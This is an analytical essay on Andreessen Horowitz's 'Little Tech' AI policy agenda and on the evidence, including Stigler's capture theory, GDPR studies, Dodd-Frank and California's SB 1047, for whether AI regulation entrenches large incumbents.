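# Andreessen Horowitz's Little Tech Agenda and the claim that AI regulation entrenches incumbents

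## What the Little Tech Agenda says and whom it speaks for

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is an American venture capital firm. It uses money from outside investors to buy shares in young technology companies, hoping a few will grow very large. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded it in 2009. They had worked together at Netscape, the early web browser company that Andreessen co-founded. The firm now also has considerable political influence. According to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), White House officials and senior Republican aides in Congress regularly call a16z before anyone else outside government when they consider a move that could affect AI companies.

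The firm's current political programme dates from 5 July 2024. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called technology startups "Little Tech", as opposed to "Big Tech" incumbents, the large companies that already hold strong positions in their markets. They wrote that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to startups.

### The document of July 2024

The two founders begin by saying that the United States led the twentieth century in technology, wealth and military power. They argue that each strength supports the others: technology drives growth and equips the military, growth pays for research and weapons, and the military deters hostile states. They acknowledge that universities, government and corporate laboratories contributed, but they give startups the leading role, from Edison and Ford to SpaceX and Tesla, and conclude that harming startups harms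 the country.

Andreessen and Horowitz argue that large companies, once startups themselves, "pull the rope ladder up behind them" through regulatory capture, the process by which a regulated industry bends rules or regulators to its own advantage. They say the resulting rules keep new companies out and the economy stagnates. As evidence, they point to productivity growth, which is lower than before the 1970s despite fifty years of computers, and to rising prices in health care, education and housing. This is thin support for such a large claim. Slow productivity growth has many possible causes, and they do not name any rule that an incumbent obtained to keep a startup out.

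They then list six complaints against the federal government, at that time under President Joe Biden:

- Agencies were using investigations, prosecutions and threats to hobble blockchain companies.
- Agencies were getting a green light to do the same to artificial intelligence.
- Agencies were pressing banks to cut off startups and founders they disliked.
- Agencies were stopping big companies from buying startups.
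- Federal buyers, above all in defence and intelligence, favoured large suppliers.
- The government was proposing a tax on unrealised capital gains, that is, on the rise in value of assets which the owner has not yet sold.

Only the complaint about federal buyers describes an advantage that incumbents have over startups. The other complaints are about burdens on startups, crypto or investors, and the founders do not show that any large company asked for those burdens. They attribute the burdens partly to startups lacking the presence in Washington that big companies have.

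Andreessen and Horowitz's broader proposals include stripping incumbents of their protections in health care, education and housing, rebuilding American manufacturing around automation, and opening defence contracting to new companies. They also want more nuclear power, more high-skilled immigration and government backing for American technology companies abroad. They say the firm will support politicians who support Little Tech, oppose those who oppose it and work in good faith with those in between, regardless of their party or their views on other issues. The founders endorsed Donald Trump later the same month.

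The Little Tech Agenda says little about AI. It has one line on AI among its complaints and mentions it twice among its proposals, as a technology for factories and for weapons. It mentions neither open-source software nor SB 1047, the AI safety bill then before California's legislature. The copy that Andreessen and Horowitz posted on Substack has the same text.

### How the firm made it an AI policy

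The firm's policy staff filled the gap with a central principle that government should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) is the fullest early statement of it. Matt Perault, a former Facebook policy official who is the firm's head of AI policy, argued that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, but lawmakers have never written a separate code for making hammers. Lawmakers treated the internet the same way, he said, placing duties on applications and users but not on the protocols beneath websites and email. Fraud, discrimination and deceptive selling are already illegal, whether or not they involve AI. In his view, prosecutors therefore need training and money more than new statutes, and any new statute should be based on evidence of a risk and have benefits that exceed its costs.

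In practice the principle excludes most of what AI safety bills contain: licences, audits, impact assessments, and duties that apply once a developer has used a certain amount of computing. Perault gave an example in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, an a16z podcast episode from September 2025 with Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs. Colorado had passed a law requiring companies to decide whether their use of AI is high-risk and, if so, to assess it for bias. Perault preferred a law that only made it illegal to use AI to break the state's anti-discrimination statute.

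I would not lean on the hammer for long.

Governments regulate how companies make some products, such as medicines and aircraft, before anyone is harmed. Perault answers the worry that rules on AI use arrive too late by saying that the law normally punishes people after they act, and that acting against people for crimes they might commit would be invasive and often useless. But testing a product differs from watching a person. Nathan Labenz raised a harder case when he interviewed Perault for The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. A company may use AI to do its AI research and deploy models internally under weaker safety standards than it applies to public releases, and the damage could be irreversible before there is any public use to regulate.

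Perault accepts that rules on how AI is used may one day prove insufficient, so the dispute is largely about how dangerous development is. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, recorded in late 2025, Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at the firm, told Perault that models could not really innovate and could work alone for a few hours at most, on very simple tasks. That description no longer fits the models of late 2026, which weakens the case for leaving development unregulated.

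The policy's second part is to protect open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify them. Startups use these models because they can build on them cheaply. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, reported that 80% of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones. Ramaswamy and Perault want the American government to buy open models, fund them and give startups access to public computing. They also want enforcers to pursue people who misuse a model instead of blaming the model.

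The third part concerns who makes the rules. The firm wants Congress to govern model development, because models cross state lines, and the states to police harmful conduct within their borders. Federal law would therefore override state law on models, which is known as pre-emption. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* sets out the details in nine points, some of which would apply to developers. Makers of the more powerful base models would have to disclose who built the model, when they released it, what period its training data covers, what it is for, which languages it handles and on what terms they offer it. They would not have to disclose the results of any safety tests they had run. A federal office would test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or evading human control. In a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, in the spring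 of 2026, Perault still called "use, not development" the cornerstone of the firm's approach.

### Who counts as Little Tech

The agenda depends on the term "Little Tech", which a16z has never defined by size, age or wealth. In a guide to liability law, the firm explains it as "startups and entrepreneurs", which doesn't settle who counts in difficult cases.

Two people who build a legal research tool on someone else's model are Little Tech by any definition, but their stake in the firm's AI policy is mixed. If they download an open-weight model and fine-tune it (train it further) on legal texts, a law that counts training costs may attribute the original developer's spending to them as well as their own. The total depends heavily on which spending is counted. For one small model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama, *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*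 (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) puts the final training run at under $1,000 and all the research behind it at closer to $1 billion. If the founders instead only rent access to a model from Google, they train nothing, and rules on development affect them only indirectly, through the price or choice of models. Rules on use apply to them directly because they sell the product. Perault accepts this and says that small companies should obey such laws like anyone else.

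A developer that has raised hundreds of millions of dollars is a harder case. Appenzeller describes typical portfolio companies as perhaps seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with any background in law. Some startups, he says, spend $100 million on training within their first twelve months. Another company, with a staff in the tens, reached revenue of $500 million a year after about 15 months of sales. a16z treats such companies as Little Tech because they have no compliance department. Perault gave the lawmakers' answer, which he called fair, that a company with that much revenue can have a general counsel on its small staff and hire outside firms for the rest. A company that can spend $100 million on training can also afford a lawyer. Appenzeller's argument about delay is stronger, because startups compete on speed and money does not easily make up for lost months.

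Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, lists OpenAI, in which the firm has invested, with Microsoft, Meta and Google as one of the giants that startups must compete against. Its growth supports that description. a16z estimates from press reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together added almost half as much revenue in 2025 as all listed software companies outside the seven largest technology groups. Yet when Appenzeller and Perault looked for a line between big and little in May 2025, they suggested a $100 billion revenue threshold from a Texas proposal and a $550 billion cut-off from a federal antitrust bill. OpenAI's revenue was then far below $100 billion, and either line would have exempted it. Appenzeller later said that most companies can cope with compliance once they reach around half a billion dollars of revenue, a threshold that would put OpenAI among the big companies.

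The firm has investments on both sides of any such line. In *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), a submission to the federal government, a16z said its funds hold investments in numerous AI developers. It also keeps backing startups as they grow, and the successful ones stop being little. In *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform*, George and Raghuram (2026) announced a larger effort to help founders scale.

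### Karpf's charge and the firm's answer

Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, replied within a week in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024), calling the agenda a venture capitalist's wish list. He argues that a16z's politics follow from its portfolio. In his account, the firm wants crypto to regulate itself and government to leave AI alone because it holds crypto companies and AI startups. It opposes Big Tech where Big Tech competes with its companies, but is glad to sell those companies to Big Tech because a sale turns its shares into cash.

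The complaint about blocked acquisitions is his best evidence. If incumbents stifle competition, selling a startup to one of them removes a competitor and strengthens the incumbent. A respectable counterargument is that investors fund startups partly because they may be able to sell them, so blocking acquisitions could leave fewer startups to begin with. Andreessen and Horowitz list the blocked sales as a wrong without making this argument.

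Andreessen and Horowitz's opposition to a tax on unrealised gains counts less against them. They wrote openly that it would kill both startups and the venture capital industry. A founder whose shares have risen on paper could owe tax before receiving the money, so founders and investors may well object for the same reason.

Andreessen's seat on Meta's board is a plainer conflict of interest. The journalist Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), said that the Little Tech talk had always rung hollow for this reason, and called Meta the most anti-little-tech company around. As a director, Andreessen owes loyalty to Meta, which is on Perault's list of giants. Meta's interests coincide with those of startups on open-weight models, since Meta released Llama and startups have built on it, but they may diverge on acquisitions or on competition in social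 media.

Four months after the agenda, the firm issued a joint policy statement with Microsoft, *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which said that Little Tech and Big Tech could work together. The signatories were Horowitz, Andreessen, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and president, Brad Smith. They asked for regulation only where its benefits exceed its costs, a focus on bad actors who misuse AI, protection for open-source models, and copyright law that lets machines learn from published work. *AI for Startups* defines Little Tech as "small businesses and startups" and drops the image of the rope ladder. The statement is awkward for the agenda because, if incumbents want regulation that shuts out startups, Microsoft, one of the largest incumbents in the world, had little reason to sign a call for less of it. Perhaps Microsoft, which sells computing to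 startups, gains more from their growth than it would from rules that keep them out. In that case incumbents do not all want the same thing, and the founders' claim about them has to be assessed company by company.

a16z also signed a July 2026 open letter defending open-weight models, as did Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta (Park, 2026, *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn’t Show*). OpenAI signed later (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

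Karpf overreaches in places. He wrote that the agenda's backers oppose a Federal Trade Commission that prevents outright fraud, but the firm's later roadmap would keep deceptive uses of AI within that agency's reach and give enforcers more money and staff. He also expected the firm to drop the phrase "Little Tech" before 2026, and it has not. A later critic, Johnston (2026), surveyed 18 of the firm's investments in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. One is Doublespeed, which runs thousands of fake social media accounts from racks of phones to pass off AI-generated advertising as the work of real people. Johnston chose the most notorious cases and does not present them as typical. They do show that strict rules on harmful use, the kind the firm says it favours, could cost it money, so they can help test whether its support for such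 rules is sincere.

The firm has two answers to the charge of self-interest. The first is that the agenda was never against large companies on principle. Perault said on the a16z podcast that the firm supports whoever agrees with it, and does not drop a policy such as pre-emption because large companies want it too. The second is that a fund lasts ten years or more, so a boom in unsafe products followed by a collapse would ruin the firm's returns. McCune admits that he can sound as if he is "pitching my book", the trader's phrase for talking up one's own holdings, but maintains that the firm's interests align with the country's.

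The point about time partly answers the charge that investors chase a quick profit, but it addresses harm to outsiders less well. An investor in a failed company can lose only the money invested, while people injured by its product may lose much more. A fund that earns its return from a few large successes can also still do well when many of its companies fail.

Karpf explains why a16z would make its argument whether or not it were true. That is a reason to check the firm's figures and look for what it leaves out, but not to think the argument false. Small companies seldom have lobbyists, so whoever speaks for them in Washington will usually have a stake in them, and the large laboratories and their trade groups have interests of their own. An investor who owns a fifth of a seven-person company can still be right about what an audit costs it. Labenz, who worries about AI risk far more than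 Perault does, considered the firm's case on its merits on The Cognitive Revolution. He disclosed that a16z had recently bought the podcast network his show belongs to. He agreed that someone should work to keep AI out of the hands of a few companies, and promised to raise one of Perault's objections to a California bill with the bill's supporters. Perault did not persuade him about secretive research inside the laboratories.

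## How regulation can protect large companies

The founders' picture of companies pulling up the rope ladder stands for an argument that can be set out in four steps:

1. Incumbents seek rules that keep rivals out.
2. The cost of obeying rules weighs more on small firms than on large ones.
3. Rules on AI will work in this way.
4. So AI regulation reduces competition.

A law that no company asked for can still ruin small firms, and an incumbent can lobby for a barrier and fail to get it. The claim that AI regulation entrenches incumbents therefore rests mainly on the costs to small firms. Incumbents' motives matter more when lawmakers decide how far to trust a large company that asks for regulation.

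### Whether incumbents seek the rules

The University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. An industry can use the government's coercive power to obtain subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that hamper substitute products (such as margarine, for butter producers) or fixed prices. Stigler thought established companies usually prefer limits on entry to subsidies, because subsidies attract new companies that take a share of the money. He argued that they often succeed because a single rule costs each voter too little to be worth studying, while the companies that benefit gain enough to organise.

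Stigler's best examples are agencies that could refuse permission to enter a market. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start since 1938, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had cut the entry of new banks by 60%. A licence requirement for AI developers would resemble these cases, but a duty to publish a safety plan resembles them much less because officials cannot use it to refuse a new company entry.

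Part of Stigler's theory conflicts with the Little Tech argument. He held that a firm's influence in an unregulated industry matches its share of output, but that political decisions also depend on firms' political strength, which gives small firms more influence than they would otherwise have. When the government rationed cheap imported oil in 1959, it kept outsiders away but favoured small companies within the industry. The smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8%.

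Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker than his examples. He compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, and found looser limits where railways carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks. He took this as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that long hauls may go with sparse population, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people, so a legislature that cared only about safety could have set the same limits. They add that the theory fitted later events badly, since the federal government deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade, and new environmental and consumer rules came in over industry's objections.

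In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss concluded that scholars had been diagnosing capture too easily. They argue that anyone who alleges it must say what the public interest would have required, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. The accuser must also show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of the shift. Showing who gained is not enough, because every rule leaves somebody better off. Carpenter and Moss criticise the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas, who found that workplace safety and environmental rules fell harder on small firms and called this predation. The finding supports the claim about costs but is little evidence of who wanted the rules.

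a16z's version does not meet this standard. McCune (2025), in *The Precautionary Empire*, wrote that groups campaigning for AI rules take money from "legacy corporations that benefit from stifling competition", but named no such corporation. He described an alliance of "baptists and bootleggers", after the preachers who wanted alcohol sales banned and the smugglers who profited from the ban. Such alliances do occur. An essay on Stigler's legacy in ProMarket accepts that special interests often exploit a legitimate public concern, though it also warns against concluding that the best amount of regulation is zero. The concern may be sound even when some of its supporters are not.

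McCune's own historical example also fits poorly with Stigler's argument. He says a patchwork of state and federal rules held back early aviation until the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 centralised regulation. That act led to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then kept new major airlines out for decades. Carpenter and Moss think the board is probably the closest thing to a proven American case of capture, though they have doubts even about that case. A single national regulator can be simpler for a startup to deal with, but it can also be easier for incumbents to use.

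A rule may be worth keeping even if capture is proven. In their concluding chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter subtract a rule's costs and the loss that capture causes from the rule's benefits. If the result is still positive, the public is better off with the captured rule than with none, and they call the capture weak. If the loss from capture is large enough to make the result negative, they call the capture strong, and abolishing the rule may be right. They suspect that strong capture is rare, and they think companies now try to weaken rules more often than they try to use them as barriers to entry.

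### What researchers have found in AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, conducted in January and February 2024. The experts were congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, and none then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition, and in two of those the expert doubted that it was happening. One said that developers did not yet have enough of a business to be worth protecting. An economist said that regulatory barriers matter little compared with training runs that cost a billion dollars.

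The first of those reasons no longer holds, since the leading developers now have large revenues to defend. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company can ask lawmakers to write its existing practices into law, which costs it nothing extra and forces competitors to spend money catching up. This explanation is more lasting, and it is the most plausible form of the rope-ladder claim for AI because it requires neither a licence nor a corrupt official. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some companies' warnings about capture, and cite a16z among their examples.

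In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched 100 news articles for 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 instances. The articles were published around the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. One of the most common patterns was the argument that regulation stifles innovation, which a16z also makes. But the researchers counted this argument as a sign of capture whether or not it was correct, so the total can't show that policy moved against the public interest.

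Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters once the researchers allowed for length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against one route to capture, in which companies swamp officials with technical material. But public comments don't show what happens in private meetings, and lobbying, including such meetings, came up as an important channel in 13 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews.

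*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially open to regulatory capture because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials depend on those companies for expertise. All of this is true of AI, and it gives companies the means to influence rules, but it doesn't determine how they will use that influence. An official who relies on a large developer's advice may end up with a rule too weak to burden any company.

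### Why the same cost weighs more on a small firm

The claim about costs does not depend on assumptions about motives. Suppose a law requires every AI company, whatever its size, to spend $2 million a year on documentation, testing and legal advice. This is a fixed compliance cost. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any actual law.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Share if the law exempts firms below $50 million |
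|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 0% |
| $60 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $100 billion | 0.002% | 0.002% |

Without an exemption, the cost as a share of revenue is 10,000 times as high for the smallest firm as for the largest. The exemption removes the cost for the smallest firm but creates a sudden increase for companies that outgrow it. A company that grows from $49 million to $51 million in revenue takes on a new $2 million cost, equal to its added revenue. Lawmakers can reduce this jump by phasing duties in. They can also make the cost rise with company size instead of staying fixed, for example by requiring more tests from companies with more users.

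In a Lawfare podcast, *Matt Perault on the Little Tech Agenda* (Frazier, Perault and Patja, 2025), Perault used impact assessments to explain where such costs come from. A company must first make a legal judgement about whether its product is high-risk under the law. It must then work out how people might misuse the product long after release, and write this up in a form that satisfies a regulator. Large companies have staff for this. Facebook's policy team grew from a dozen or two to several hundred people while Perault worked there, whereas some of the startups he now advises have no general counsel. A startup can hire outside help if it has the money.

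Audits also take up employees' time, in addition to the auditor's fee. Perault, who had helped with a human rights assessment at Facebook, recalled that someone inside a company has to arrange the auditor's meetings, find the documents and explain how the company works. In a very small firm, that person may be a founder or an engineer who would otherwise be building the product.

This is a believable account from someone who has seen both kinds of company, but it contains no measurements. Perault acknowledged that the effect of different rules on startups is hard to know for certain, and proposed trial regulations that would produce data. On another podcast, the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* (2025), he was asked whether a16z was interested in studying the effects of rules empirically. He said the firm would be more effective if it gathered evidence to support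 the ideas it has. That is an advocate's approach to evidence, so judging the claim depends more on outside research.

### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

Much of that research concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data that took effect in May 2018. The GDPR makes only limited concessions to small firms, so it is a fair test of what happens when a rule applies to nearly everyone.

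*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020) recorded which outside suppliers' software ran on more than 27,000 leading websites before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to be enforced. Such software might place advertisements or count visitors. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of suppliers by 15% for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%. According to the published version, the market shares of suppliers owned by Google and Facebook rose most.

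This is good evidence that a privacy law can favour incumbents, but fixed compliance costs may not be the cause. In a presentation of the work, Johnson and colleagues suggested either that large suppliers have more resources for compliance, or that websites that must choose prefer them because their products are better. In both cases the websites decided which suppliers to drop, and those facing larger potential penalties dropped more. An exemption for small suppliers would not have removed the websites' worry about their own liability. An AI law could have the same effect if it made hospitals or banks liable for the models they buy and they chose well-known suppliers to reduce their risk.

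The overall changes in supplier use and concentration had also disappeared by the end of 2018, though Johnson and colleagues found that the impact lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) finds a larger and longer-lasting effect among the 4.1 million apps it tracked in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It attributes the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and finds that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to launch them, it estimates that the law reduces both app use and the value consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

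Many of the apps that left may have been abandoned or worthless, so the fall in entry is stronger evidence. The number of new apps that went on to succeed also fell, by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, which also notes that apps became less intrusive. The main difficulty is that Google was removing low-quality apps from its store during the same years. Without Google's records, researchers can't easily separate the effect of those removals from the effect of the law, especially for exits. The estimated loss to consumers also doesn't include the value of their privacy.

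The third kind of evidence, investment, is the closest to a16z's own business. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR. They found that European technology ventures made fewer deals and raised less money relative to American ones after the law. The comparison covers only the short run. If investors moved money from Europe to America, the law also raised the American figures, and the gap overstates Europe's loss. A fall in funding also hurts startups but doesn't necessarily make any incumbent larger.

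These studies support the view that a broad rule can reduce entry and sometimes shift business to large companies. They do not show how much of the damage came from fixed costs, the part an exemption could remove.

### The Dodd-Frank comparison

a16z prefers an American example. After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to make banks safer. McCune writes that more than a thousand small community banks have closed since then while the largest banks have grown, because only large banks could afford the lawyers.

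The number of banks was falling long before Dodd-Frank. The United States had about 14,000 commercial banks in the mid-1980s and fewer than 7,000 by the time the law passed in 2010. Failures and mergers both contributed, and mergers became easier once states and then Congress lifted old limits on branches and on banking across state lines. At the earlier pace, well over a thousand more banks would have disappeared after 2010 even without Dodd-Frank, so the count alone is weak evidence that the law made things worse. McCune would have to show that small banks closed faster than they otherwise would have, or that fewer people started them. New banks did become very rare after 2010, which is better evidence for his case than the closures, although very low interest rates were also making a new bank a poor investment.

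The claim that regulation can protect large companies has serious support. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory, holds that Dodd-Frank's high administrative costs drove out many smaller banks. He makes a similar point about required tests for new medicines, which large drug companies can afford more easily than small ones. But he presents both as side effects of rules that may do more good than harm. By McCune's own account, Congress meant Dodd-Frank to rein in Wall Street. If it ended up helping the largest banks, it is an example of uneven costs, but not evidence that those banks sought the law.

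### When rules help small firms

Regulation can also put large companies at a disadvantage. A duty that applies only to companies above a certain size, as in the last column of the table, raises their costs but not those of their smaller rivals. Antitrust law restrains incumbents directly by blocking some mergers and punishing companies that abuse their dominance. Perault supports enforcing it but wants the government to allow mergers that help competition.

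Rules can make customers more willing to buy from a company they have never heard of. A hospital may trust a famous supplier's assurances and ignore a startup's, but if both have passed the same respected test, the startup's lack of a reputation matters less. This benefit depends on a test that startups can afford and that separates good products from bad. a16z makes a similar argument about crypto. McCune wrote that a strong legal framework would weed out bad actors and give honest builders "a fair shot to innovate", and that entrepreneurs can work within rules but not with uncertainty. He does not explain why clear rules on developing AI could never have the same effect.

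Large companies have advantages over startups even without regulation. Perault grants that they already lead in AI because of the computing power and data it requires. Many also own the search engines, phones or office software through which people will encounter AI products. A startup can lose to these companies in a country with no AI law, so a fall in the number of competitors would not by itself show that regulation was to blame.

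AI rules could entrench incumbents through compliance costs only if they reached small companies or frightened those companies' customers. Much of the cost would also have to be fixed, and large compared with a newcomer's other expenses. The $2 million in the example would add 2% to the training bill of one of the startups Appenzeller described, which spend $100 million on training in their first year. For a company with $10 million in revenue that adapts someone else's model, the same $2 million could determine whether it survives. The delay that worries Appenzeller could do either company more harm than the expense.

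## Whether AI safety laws fall on startups

a16z developed its case against AI safety laws largely by fighting one bill. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024 to reduce the risk of the most powerful AI models causing a catastrophe. In an interview that a16z published, Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, called the bill a "regressive tax" and "blatant regulatory capture". A tax is regressive when it takes a larger share from those who have less, so the charge depends on which companies would have had to comply.

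### What SB 1047 required

The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final text that both houses passed that August, covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and that much computing cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. Few developers were close to this. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the FLOP threshold.

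Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol and publish a copy with any secrets removed. Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers did not need a licence, but they had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

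The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. Those penalties would have grown with the size of the model, while the audit and the protocol would have been closer to fixed compliance costs.

Wiener amended the bill several times, and the two sides often argued about different texts. The most important changes came in mid-August, after a16z had sent its main letter of objection.

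| | Committee version, June 2024 | Final version, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| When a fine-tuned model counts as a new covered model | From 3×10^25 FLOP, at any cost | From 3×10^25 FLOP, if it costs over $10 million |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Annual statement of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | No penalty of perjury |
| What a developer must be able to shut down | The covered model, and any derivatives it controls | Only models and derivatives it controls |
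| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency and a nine-member board |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

A derivative here means a copy of a covered model, or a version with changes too small to make it a new covered model. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, adds that developers could now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Other changes made the bill stricter. Audits would start two years earlier, and the final text plainly covered a developer's internal use of its own model. In July, the law firm Foley (2024) had found it unclear whether the bill covered this.

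### The two letters

In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) told the two investment firms on 1 July that the bill applied only to large laboratories, not startups. Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied in a letter on 2 August that even early-stage AI startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). As evidence, he said that several of the firm's companies had raised well over that amount to pay for training.

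The bill applied only to models that each took more than 10^26 FLOP of computing. The money a startup has raised is the wrong measure of whether the bill would have covered it, because that money may pay for several models and many failed experiments. Ramaswamy did not name a startup that the bill would have covered. But Wiener's claim was also too broad, because the bill did not exempt young companies, and a startup that trained a large enough model would have had the same duties as Google.

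a16z had a better case on fine-tuning. The text at the time set a limit for fine-tuned models in FLOP but none in dollars, and from 2027 the Frontier Model Division could have lowered the FLOP limit. The Assembly committee had already suggested a reason to do so. It noted that a model's behaviour can begin to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text), whereas GPT-4's original training had reportedly used 13 trillion. A startup could therefore have come under the law without any new vote in the legislature. The $10 million floor, which no agency could change, removed that danger in August.

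Ramaswamy went further and said the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way. This was wrong even under the earlier text. The duties fell on a "developer", and a company became one only by training a covered model or fine-tuning one beyond the threshold. A startup that made smaller changes had no duties, and the original developer remained responsible for the modified model.

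Ramaswamy also warned that the law would cover more models over time, because the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1 times a year. He said Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4 already exceeded 3×10^25 FLOP, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning. These were original models, and they fell below the 10^26 threshold for those. He was right that the largest models would soon pass 10^26. At the growth rate he cited, a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP would have a 10^26 successor in about ten months.

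He compared the threshold to the American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" slower than a modern phone. The comparison fails because SB 1047 also set a minimum training cost, so models would drop out of coverage as computing got cheaper. Suppose, using illustrative prices, that a 10^26 FLOP model costs $150 million in the first year and the price of computing falls by 30% a year, while the largest models grow at a16z's rate.

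| Year | Cost of a 10^26 FLOP model | Size of the largest model | Cost of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 million | 1×10^26 FLOP | $150 million |
| 2 | $105 million | 4.1×10^26 FLOP | $431 million |
| 3 | $74 million | 1.7×10^27 FLOP | $1.24 billion |

In the third year, a startup could train a 10^26 FLOP model without coming under the law, while the largest developer would be spending twelve times the $100 million threshold. In *Guide to SB 1047*, published in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz was very confident that 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $100 million by January 2027. The Assembly committee worried that if cheap models of that size turned out to be dangerous, only new legislation could bring them back under the law. More companies could still have become covered, but only by spending over $100 million on computing for a single model.

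The most alarming claims concerned perjury. Y Combinator had said that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse, and Wiener answered that perjury requires a deliberate lie. Ramaswamy largely accepted this, but objected that company officers would have to swear to uncertain judgements about risk, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every danger they could think of. That is a believable account of how cautious companies behave, but it doesn't support the claim that developers could be jailed for an honest mistake. According to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), the bill contained no criminal violations by late August.

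a16z and Wiener disagreed about how the shutdown rule applied to open-weight models. a16z read it as covering every copy of a model, including copies that other people had downloaded, which no developer could switch off. Wiener said it applied only to models in the developer's control. The bill's earlier text gave a16z some support because it listed "a covered model" without mentioning control. But it also classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, and developers had to be able to shut down only the derivatives they controlled. The August text resolved the ambiguity in favour of Wiener's reading.

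In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely calls the shutdown claim false, which is harsh given the earlier wording. His other example is more damaging. According to a16z, developers would have to prove that nobody could possibly use their models for certain hazardous purposes, but the bill asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Ramaswamy later quoted that clause in his August letter and complained that it was vague.

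a16z also worried about startups that rent access to a model and would lose it if the state shut the model down. The attorney general would first have had to persuade a court, and under the June text only harm or an imminent threat could justify an order to shut down or delete a model. The final bill no longer named those remedies, though a court could still have stopped a developer from selling a model until it dealt with an unreasonable risk. A startup could have lost its supplier this way, but only in an emergency or after a serious failure by the developer.

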